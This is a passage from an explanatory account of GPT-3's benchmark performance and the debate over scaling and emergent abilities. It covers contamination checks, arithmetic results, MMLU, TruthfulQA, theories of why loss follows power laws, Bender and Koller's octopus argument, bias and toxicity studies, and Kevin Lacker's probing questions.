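Brown and colleagues measured that rise by training eight models of the same design, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They tested each model with no worked examples (zero-shot), with one, and with a few (few-shot). On multiple-choice questions, they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, usually after adjusting for the option's length. On other questions, the model wrote the answer.

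Neighbouring sizes in this series differ by a factor of two or three, except for the last two, which differ by a factor of 13. A score that rose steadily between 13 and 175 billion parameters would look like a jump because there is no model in between. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had 2,400 training tokens per parameter and the largest had fewer than two, far below the 20 that DeepMind later recommended. The curves therefore probably understate what the largest model's compute could have achieved with a better balance of parameters and text.

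The summary chart in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" averages accuracy over 42 benchmarks. The zero-shot average rises steadily with model size, and the few-shot average rises faster, so larger models gained more from worked examples. Brown and colleagues warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. It combines tests on which guessing scores 50% with tests on which guessing scores almost nothing, so the same five-point rise can represent different amounts of improvement.

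### Results on single benchmarks

The table gives GPT-3's scores on eight benchmarks, next to the best earlier result that Brown and colleagues cited. Most of those earlier results came from models fine-tuned for the test. The CoQA and DROP scores give partial credit for overlapping words, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
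|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible ending | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| ARC, harder set | School science | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | Factual queries | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
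| RACE, high school | English comprehension exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

GPT-3 improved greatly on GPT-2 in 15 months. The zero-shot score on CoQA rose from 55 to 81.5. With examples in the prompt, the score for translating French into English rose from 11.5 to 39.2 BLEU. Translation out of English was weaker, especially into Romanian, where GPT-3 scored 21.0 and the best system trained for the task scored 38.5. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English.

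GPT-3's clearest success was on TriviaQA, where it beat the earlier record of 68.0 without looking anything up. That record belonged to a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. Scores also rose smoothly with model size, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models absorb more facts.

Earlier in 2020, another group of researchers had used LAMBADA to argue that more hardware and data were not the way forward, since doubling model size had raised the record by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 then raised it by 18 points. Much of that gain came from the prompt. GPT-2's wrong answers had mostly been reasonable continuations that did not end the sentence, because nothing in the text indicated that the missing word was the last one. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones first. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by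 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one solved exercise, accuracy was always lower than with none.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and how well the tester has explained the task. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples in the prompt and 41.5% with 64. A low score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

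SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, allows a direct comparison between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models. GPT-3 was given 32 examples per task and averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large, so a company with labelled data and a single task had little reason to switch. GPT-3's advantage was that it needed hardly any labelled data. It beat BERT-Large's average with fewer than eight examples per task.

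Scores on individual tasks varied widely around that average. On COPA, which tests choosing the likelier cause or effect, GPT-3 scored 92.0% and came second on the public leaderboard. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the WiC task and none worked. ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, uses questions that people selected because earlier models got them wrong. Every model up to 13 billion parameters scored about 33% on it, which is chance. On the hardest round, the largest model closed almost half of the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system.

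Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text because it reads only from left to right. That may have made the task harder, but in 2022 Google's PaLM, also a left-to-right model, scored above chance on WiC with 540 billion parameters.

### Had GPT-3 seen the questions before?

Some of GPT-3's training text and some of the benchmarks came from the web, and the two overlapped. OpenAI had tried to remove the overlap before training, but a bug left part of it in, and retraining was too expensive. Instead, the team flagged every test question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text and compared scores with and without the flagged questions.

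This method flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing them hardly changed most scores. For the reading tests, the training data contained the passages but, in every case the team checked by hand, not the questions and answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, removing the flagged 29% of questions lowered the score by 3 points. The score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by about as much, so the flagged questions may have been easier. Memorisation does not seem to explain the main results, though the team could not rule out that the unflagged questions were easier in some way that hid its effect.

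### Arithmetic and sudden gains

Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text. For arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each type, wrote them as plain questions and counted only exact answers as correct. The table gives the few-shot results for the two largest models.

| Problem | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
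| 2-digit addition | about half right | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | about half right | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| 3-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| 5-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| 2-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

The seven smaller models' results gave little reason to expect GPT-3's 80% accuracy on three-digit addition. GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The team found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake people also make. But accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer, so GPT-3 had not reliably learned the method taught in school, which works for numbers of any length.

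Progress on word puzzles was mostly smoother. GPT-3 removed random punctuation from inside a word 67% of the time and solved the easier anagrams 40% of the time. No model of any size could reverse the letters of a word. OpenAI's models process tokens that cover about 0.7 of a word on average, so they never receive the letters separately, and adding parameters alone might not overcome this limitation.

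### Telling model-written news from human news

Brown and colleagues also tested whether people could distinguish GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website, had the models write matching articles of about 200 words, and asked around 80 Americans per model whether a person or a machine had written each article. Participants were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3. Random guessing would give 50%. A second test of GPT-3 with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%.

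Most of the fall in detection rates occurred among the smallest models. Readers identified the 125-million-parameter model's articles as machine-written 76% of the time, but those of the 350-million-parameter model, which is smaller than GPT-2, only 61% of the time. A further 500-fold increase in size lowered the rate by another 9 points. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether text reads smoothly, which fairly small models had nearly mastered. It did not measure whether the articles were true, and they were very unlikely to be, since the models were given only a headline. Stanford HAI listed machine-written text that people cannot identify among its main findings for 2020, but limited the claim to "some constrained applications".

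Small losses of meaning can matter more than fluency to an editor or a lawyer. When Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 correct clumsy English, it rewrote a sentence about arranging for John "to rent a house cheap" in good English but left out "cheap".

### MMLU and knowledge of academic subjects

By 2020, language benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy for models. Models had passed the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year of its release, and had almost matched the human score on SuperGLUE about a year after that test appeared. Yet researchers did not think the models understood language as well as people do. In September 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a harder test, now known as MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional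 law and medicine. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free sources. Workers without special training got 34.5% right. The team estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses.

GPT-3's results changed unevenly with model size. The sizes are the ones Hendrycks and colleagues gave for the four versions OpenAI offered to outside users.

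| Model | Average score with up to five examples |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 25.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 26.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion, fine-tuned | 48.9% |

The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, although they had improved steadily with size on HellaSwag and SuperGLUE. UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned on other question-answering tests, beat the largest GPT-3 with a sixteenth of the parameters. Even its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, reached 29.3%, so the knowledge needed to beat guessing on MMLU evidently did not require 175 billion parameters. The smaller GPT-3 models may have known some of the answers but failed to pick the right letter in this format, though the experiment can't show this.

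GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could complete the acronym that American schools use to teach the order of operations, but it calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. It also did badly on professional law and on judging moral scenarios. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, so users could not safely rely on its own estimate of whether an answer was right.

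DeepMind's Gopher raised the average to 60.0% in December 2021, and its Chinchilla raised it to 67.6% three months later. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* notes that Chinchilla's score was already above what forecasters in 2021 had expected for June 2023. Scores still varied by subject. Chinchilla passed 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of these lower scores may be due to chance, since a subject can have as few as 100 questions, which gives a sampling error of about five points.

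### Tests on which size helped little or did harm

Rae and colleagues at DeepMind compared Gopher with smaller models on a much larger collection of 152 tasks. They found that size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logical and mathematical reasoning. This matches GPT-3's weak subjects on MMLU. Since DeepMind trained Gopher on different text, the pattern was probably not specific to OpenAI's models.

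On some tests, larger models did worse. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as the belief that smashing a mirror brings bad luck. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million parameters.

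The explanation is that the models learn to predict human writing. People often write that a broken mirror brings bad luck, so a model that predicts well should give that answer a high probability. On such questions, a model can become less truthful as it gets better at prediction, and its developers would see only that its loss had fallen. However, Lin and colleagues selected many of TruthfulQA's questions by keeping those that GPT-3 got wrong, which biases the test against the largest GPT-3 in particular. The result for GPT-J suggests that this selection does not fully explain the lower truthfulness of larger models.

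*Life after BERT* (2022) found that the effect of size differed between families of models. It tested them on oLMpics, a set of six small reasoning tasks that include negation and comparing facts. All the models scored near chance on three tasks. On the rest, GPT-2's scores showed no clear trend with size, and the 762-million-parameter version usually did as well as or better than the one twice as large. Larger versions of T5 did consistently better on most tasks but consistently worse on one. The largest GPT-2 is only 13 times the size of the smallest, so a trend could have appeared in larger models. Still, one could not assume that doubling a model's size would improve any given skill.

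GPT-3 could therefore fairly be called "general" in one sense, because a single model improved on most of a large and varied set of tests without training for any of the tasks. But its performance was uneven, and its weakest areas included calculation and law, where people pay for correct answers.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases like three-digit addition and MMLU in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. If such abilities are common, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do.

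In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of *k* tokens and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{k}$$

The table shows what happens as *p* rises steadily.

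| Probability of each token being right | One-token answer | Five-token answer | Ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

On the ten-token task, a model's per-token accuracy could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and the model would still look useless. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model assigned the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option.

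A rough calculation suggests that scoring whole answers as right or wrong exaggerated GPT-3's jump in arithmetic but did not create all of it. If the answer to a three-digit addition is treated as three independent digits, GPT-3, which scored 80.2%, got each digit right 93% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored under 10%, did so less than 46% of the time. Doubling the accuracy per digit is a large improvement, but it took place over a 13-fold increase in size, with no model in between to show how gradual it was.

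The two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as an ability, and less about the data. Wei and colleagues had themselves reported that on several emergent tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved before their accuracy did. That loss is the more useful measure for a researcher who wants to predict progress. But someone using a model to do accounts needs every digit to be right, so for them the model does go from useless to useful over a short range of sizes. Gradual improvement per token helps a forecaster only if somebody has measured it for the task, and most scores published in 2020 were plain accuracies.

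Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested how well benchmark scores could be forecast, using 36 models of different sizes and 11 designs. It estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training data, fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score using the weaker models, and checked the predictions against the stronger ones. For averages over many tasks, the error across a tenfold increase in compute was about 6 percentage points. On single tasks, more than half of the predictions had an error below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, particularly on multiple-choice tests.

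Extrapolating benchmark scores works only once they have begun to rise. As Epoch AI notes, data from poorly performing models is of little use for predicting a steep rise later. An analyst in 2020 with results from only the three smaller GPT-3 models would have predicted that MMLU scores would stay at 25%, but the next larger model scored 43.9%.

Scores on particular tasks remain much harder to forecast than loss, though developers have since had some success with suitable tasks and scoring rules. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself, and said that some other abilities remained hard to predict. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for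 Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up, such as which text researchers used to measure the loss, could completely alter the trend.

Older benchmarks such as MMLU are no longer useful for comparing leading models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and by early 2025 the best models scored above 90%, higher than the estimate for experts. A 2024 audit estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so scores have little room to improve, and differences of a point or two between leading models in 2026 mean almost nothing.

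## Theoretical arguments on whether predicting text yields general ability

Scores on individual benchmarks were too irregular to extrapolate, so some writers argued from the nature of text prediction itself. One side held that predicting text well requires knowledge and reasoning, so a model that keeps improving must eventually acquire both. The other held that text lacks something essential that more training on text can't supply. A few researchers tried to explain why loss falls as a power law, which bears on how far it can fall.

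### The pretraining argument

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3, Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that predicting text yields general ability. Branwen argued that what people write depends on logic, causes and facts about the world, so a model can't predict it perfectly without somehow capturing these. During training, the model learns the easy regularities first, so more and more of the remaining error comes from passages that require knowledge or reasoning.

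Branwen measured loss in bits per character, where one bit is 0.69 nats. His numbers are illustrative, based on watching small networks learn to write one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| about 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space occurs |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and basic punctuation |
| under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
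| about 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | As much as a human reader who guesses the next character |

The skills a model learns later reduce its loss very little. Branwen's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between the two pronouns has one more bit of loss than a model that always gets it right. Over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's figure of under 0.02, but any reader would notice the mistake. Rarer mistakes add even less to the loss. If a story describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, the error might add one bit in 10,000 characters, or 0.0001 bits per character.

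Branwen estimated that models were more than 0.4 bits per character worse than people at predicting text. He argued that this gap came from everything the models still got wrong, including common sense, long arguments and other people's motives. He questioned how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it could predict every text as well as a person can. Such a model, he added, could at least replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

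The conclusion follows if the model matches people on every text. But researchers measure average loss, and a model can match people on average by being better at the easy parts and worse at the hard ones. GPT-3's loss was about 1.73 nats, or 2.5 bits, per token. A token covers about four characters, so its loss was roughly 0.6 bits per character. That was already below the human figure of 0.7, though this rough conversion ignores differences between the texts. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested people in 2022 and found them worse at predicting the next token than even one of the smallest GPT-3 models, which plainly lacked most human abilities. Matching people's average loss is therefore not enough for the argument, and nobody has a practical way to measure whether a model matches them on every text.

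### Why a network might learn the skill and not just the answers

A model could also lower its loss by memorising its training data. Branwen argued that memorising becomes less effective than learning a general method once the data are large and varied enough. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. A table of the answers soon takes up more of the network than a general method would, and still fails on sums it does not contain. Training should then favour the general method. In CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned only those levels, while programs trained on thousands began to handle new ones.

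GPT-3's arithmetic only partly fits this account, because its accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit additions to about 10% on five-digit ones. Branwen attributed part of the drop to how the model's tokens split up numbers, and noted that writing numbers with commas markedly improved five-digit addition. That makes the low score weaker evidence against a general method, but the improvement doesn't show that GPT-3 had learned one.

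Branwen distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, such as the Transformer, they need only train larger networks on more data. Sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers have to invent the right components, roughly like the parts of a brain, one at a time, though each improves with scale. GPT-3 was evidence for the strong version because OpenAI had not designed it to learn tasks from examples in a prompt. Later systems are less clean tests of it because developers also trained them on images, human ratings and rewards for completing tasks.

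### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen wrote that before GPT-3 the pretraining argument had never convinced him and felt "too much like a magic trick". Researchers already knew of methods that would solve AI in theory but need impossibly large computers, and text prediction might have been another. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or networks far too large to build. The Transformer might stop improving at a poor level of performance, or a model might keep absorbing facts and phrases without ever learning to reason.

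The pronoun example shows why this last worry was serious. Training favors whatever reduces average loss, and a skill that reduces it by a hundredth of a bit competes with many facts and phrases that reduce it as much. Branwen changed his mind because of GPT-3's results, and had no new argument that resolved the doubts. In 2020 the theory therefore gave a reason to think that reasoning would help a model predict text, but experiments were needed to find out whether training would produce reasoning in a model of affordable size.

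### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) took the opposing view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), arguing that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they meant the text itself, and by meaning they meant the link between the text and something outside language, above all what the speaker is trying to communicate. They concluded that a language model has nothing from which to learn this link because it receives only the text.

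In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and studies the messages for as long as it likes, but has never seen anything they describe. It then cuts off one of the islanders and answers in their place. The other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. Another time, a bear attacks her, and she asks what to do with the two sticks she has grabbed. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away, because it knows nothing about coconuts, sticks or bears beyond the words.

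They also gave GPT-2 prompts about the bear and some simple arithmetic. It failed, and they suggested that no model trained purely on text could do simple arithmetic. GPT-3 soon proved this wrong by getting every two-digit addition right. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the debate, Branwen also tried several of their prompts on GPT-3. It got the arithmetic right and, after he reworked the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. The essay gives this limited credit, since a person in danger shouldn't have to rework a question to get help. Bender said that the octopus was meant to show what a language model's input lacks, and that it didn't matter whether the octopus could fool anyone.

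*To Dissect an Octopus* develops a reply in the tradition of Alan Turing, who proposed testing what machines can do instead of asking whether they think. By that standard, the octopus only has to send text. If people's knowledge of the world affects what they write, a learner with enough of their writing might be able to predict what they would write next, whether or not it connects the words to anything in the world. Language models also have far richer text to learn from than the octopus does, because the web contains many accounts of bears by people who have encountered them.

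Another reply is that GPT-2's wrong answers don't prove that it lacked the relevant knowledge. The octopus is tested on the task it practises, imitating one islander, but GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and a likely continuation need not be true, as TruthfulQA later showed. When a researcher asked Google's BERT to complete "A robin is not a", its top suggestions included "robin" and "bird". People also mention black sheep more readily than white ones, because they rarely bother to report the obvious. Whether a model lacks knowledge or only fails to express it matters less for practical use, since the knowledge is of little use until someone finds a way to elicit it.

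Bender and Koller's empirical claim is that a system trained only on text will always fail some text-based task. This is hard to test because they did not say which task, and a system that passes one test may fail the next. *To Dissect an Octopus* suggests asking which abilities a system can learn from text alone, which experiments can test one ability at a time. Bender and Koller's other claim, that success on such tasks would not amount to understanding, is about the meaning of the word. If someone defines understanding as a link to things outside language, test scores cannot settle this claim.

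For a forecast of usefulness, only the empirical claim matters. A law firm that wants contracts drafted can check the contracts. But Bender and Koller also warned that people readily see meaning in fluent text, even when they know that simple rules produced it, which was a good reason in 2020 not to judge GPT-3 by a few impressive samples. A sceptic who takes this caution too far, and blames the test whenever a system passes, could never learn that they were wrong. One designer of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, said in 2015 that if a statistical system passed it, the test was not what its designers had thought. She was right in this case, because researchers later found flaws in the test.

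### Why loss might fall as a power law

Neither side explained why loss falls so steadily. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a geometric explanation. They assumed that a network represents its data using a limited number of independent directions of variation. This number, *d*, is called the intrinsic dimension. The network divides the resulting space into small regions and fits a simple function in each.

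If each region has width *s*, the network needs about *s*<sup>−d</sup> regions, and the number of regions it can fit grows with its parameters *N*. A straight-line fit to a smooth curve has an error proportional to *s*². The usual losses grow as the square of that error, so

$$L \propto s^4, \quad N \propto s^{-d}, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

With four dimensions, doubling the parameters halves the loss. With 53, the exponent is 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured for language, and multiplying the parameters by a thousand makes each region only about 12% narrower. The network's representation of the data changes gradually, which would explain why the curve is smooth over a wide range of sizes. The theory is also consistent with the earlier finding that different network designs have similar exponents, since the dimension depends mostly on the data and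 the task.

Researchers can test this theory by estimating *d* separately, from the distances between a trained network's internal responses to different inputs. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled, and found that *d* was close to 4 divided by the exponent. They found the same for a simple image classifier. They also had networks imitate the sum of two unrelated functions, one of three inputs and one of six. As predicted, the exponent depended on the harder function, not the total number of inputs.

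Sharma and Kaplan's prediction matched the results for language poorly. In the smallest GPT-2, they measured a dimension *d* of at least 90, which would give an exponent of 0.044 or less. They had allowed for larger exponents by treating 4/*d* as a minimum, since data with a simple structure can be easier to learn, but a minimum is a much weaker prediction than an exact value. Their method of measuring dimension also becomes unreliable above about 20, and their estimate fell to about 7 when they used a single passage of text instead of many. They acknowledged that one number might not describe language well.

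Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, explained the curve by the rarity of most things worth learning. His model learner only memorises. Each example is an item with a fixed label, and the learner makes an error only when it meets an item for the first time. If item *i* appears with probability θ<sub>i</sub>, the expected error after *n* examples is

$$E_n = \sum_i \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n$$

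The term in brackets is the chance that item *i* has not appeared in *n* draws. As *n* grows, common items soon contribute almost nothing to the sum, and the error comes from ever rarer ones. Hutter showed that if the frequency of the *i*th most common item falls as *i*<sup>−(1+a)</sup>, the error falls as *n*<sup>−a/(1+a)</sup>. Kaplan's team found an exponent of 0.095 for training data, which requires *a* to be about 0.1. Item frequencies would then fall slightly faster than 1/*i*, close to the pattern of word frequencies in English. The match is suggestive, but words are not necessarily the items that a language model learns.

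In Hutter's theory, the shape of the learning curve depends on how frequent the items are. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/*n*, much faster than in most experiments. Slow power laws are therefore not inevitable, and researchers can test the theory by training the same network on data with different frequencies.

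Hutter's result weakens the case for treating a smooth loss curve as evidence of growing intelligence. His learner can't reason or generalise at all, yet its error follows the same kind of curve. We would expect this curve if a model were acquiring the deeper skills that Branwen described, but also if it were just memorising more rare facts. To tell which is happening, researchers have to test the model on problems it can't have memorised.

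Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the geometric theory in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). They distinguished two reasons why more data or parameters help. If a model's size is fixed, more data brings it closer to the best a model of that size can do, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/*D* whatever the task. If size is not a constraint, more data lets the model capture finer detail, and the exponent depends on the data's structure. Experiments can test whether the exponent is the same for every task in the first case and whether it varies between datasets in the second. The slow improvement of large language models belongs to the second case, so their exponent still has to be measured.

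### Later theories of rare skills and nested rules

Michaud and colleagues applied a similar idea to skills in 2023. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a network in their "quantization model" learns discrete skills in order of how often the training text requires them. It can learn each skill suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly, which would explain why scores on single benchmarks jump when the loss curve does not. The model also implies that networks learn rare skills late, even if people find them easy.

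Hutter's items have no parts, whereas a sentence consists of phrases, which consist of words. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) adds this structure, using artificial languages with several levels of rules. When all the rules are equally common, a network that learns to classify the resulting strings improves along an S-shaped curve. The steepest part comes at about

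$$P^* = v\,m^L$$

training examples, where *v* is the number of symbols, *m* the number of ways to write each symbol at the level below, and *L* the number of levels. With 20 symbols and 5 ways to write each, three levels need about 2,500 examples and four levels need 12,500. Experiments with image-recognition networks confirmed this pattern.

When some rules are much rarer than others, classification again follows a power law whose exponent depends on how rare they are, as in Hutter's model. For next-token prediction, however, the rules' frequencies change the details of the curve but not its overall exponent. Researchers could test the two theories by making the rare constructions in a training text even rarer. The exponent should change if Hutter's model is right but not if the newer theory is. The newer result comes from artificial grammars, and it is uncertain how closely English resembles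 them. As Zhao notes, several incompatible simplified models can explain the same observation, so a theory that reproduces a power law has not necessarily identified its cause.

### What a forecaster could use in 2020

For a forecaster, Sharma and Kaplan's most useful prediction was that the largest network size at which the power law still holds would grow exponentially with the data's dimension. They had tested this only on their small imitation networks. Language seemed to have a very high dimension, so models could plausibly keep improving with size far beyond GPT-3. Sharma and Kaplan also listed things that could end the trend earlier, such as a shortage of data or the entropy of the text.

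Neither this theory nor the pretraining argument predicted a date, since that depended on how much developers would spend and how fast hardware and methods improved. Neither predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen wrote in the essay that he didn't know what a better model would learn, or know of anyone who did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would be able to do.

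## Tests designed to expose GPT-3's failures

Users couldn't predict from theory or average scores where GPT-3 would go wrong, so some looked for questions it would answer incorrectly. In the second half of 2020, a programmer, two academic critics and a medical start-up published their results. All of them found failures quickly. Agreeing on what a failure meant was harder, because a small change to the prompt often turned a wrong answer into a right one.

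### Weaknesses that OpenAI reported

Brown and colleagues described several of GPT-3's weaknesses in the paper that introduced it. In long passages the model repeated itself, lost coherence, contradicted earlier statements and sometimes added sentences unrelated to the rest. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, even though it did well on PIQA, which tests the same subject. It also needed far more training text than a person sees in a lifetime.

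"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, argued that pure text prediction would probably run into limits and that greater size would not fix all of the model's failures. It suggested adding human judgements, images, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers later used all three.

GPT-3 was also awkward to run because its parameters, at two bytes each, took up 350 gigabytes, about eleven times the memory of a 32-gigabyte data-centre processor of the time. Electricity was a small part of the cost. OpenAI estimated that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages.

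To look for bias, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, a male word was more likely to come next. Describing the worker as "competent" made this tendency stronger. In GPT-3's passages about Islam, "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" were among the 40 words most typical of that religion compared with others.

### Toxic text, religious bias and "stochastic parrots"

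Outside researchers measured these problems in more detail. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) collected about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and scored models' continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. When the opening was harmless, GPT-3 still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts about half the time. If every opening were equally risky, that would be about 3% per attempt, which is low for one user but high for a company serving millions. A version of GPT-2 with less than a thousandth of the parameters had almost the same rate. Better prediction had not reduced toxicity, presumably because toxic text is part of what the models learn to predict.

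Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) asked GPT-3 to continue "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations involved violence. Violence was much rarer when they named other religious groups. Adding a flattering phrase about Muslims before the prompt lowered the rate to 20% when they used the most effective adjectives they found, but a user would have had to know about the bias to counteract it.

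In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. They made three main arguments:

- Training costs money and energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are often those least likely to benefit from English-language models.
- A huge collection of web text is not a representative one. GPT-2's text came from pages linked on Reddit, whose American users were about two-thirds men. Filters that delete pages containing sexual words also delete much of what gay and transgender people write about themselves. Nobody can properly document a collection too large to inspect.
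- Readers find meaning in fluent text even when a system has assembled it from word statistics "without any reference to meaning", so they may trust it too much.

Only the last argument relies on the view behind Bender's octopus example, that a model trained on text has no access to meaning. The others would hold even if GPT-3 understood everything it wrote. The argument about energy was weaker than it looked. In 2021, engineers at Google recalculated one of the highest published estimates, for an automated search for better network designs, and found that it was 88 times too high. They also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted about 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is a lot for one experiment but little for a product with many users.

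### Kevin Lacker's questions

The software engineer Kevin Lacker put 48 questions to GPT-3 in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (July 2020). He used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which begins with five factual questions and their correct answers.

GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions, correctly answering how many legs a frog has, who was president in 1801 and whom Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. Its only error in five comparisons of weight was to rate a pencil heavier than a toaster. Lacker then tried questions that nobody would normally ask. GPT-3 answered that his foot had two eyes, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

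GPT-3 also failed at simple procedures. When asked which number comes before 10,000, it answered "Nine thousand and ninety-nine". It wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list but could not reverse a list of eight numbers itself. Lacker described putting a pencil in a box that held a marble and a paper clip, then removing the marble, and asked what was left. GPT-3's answer left out the pencil.

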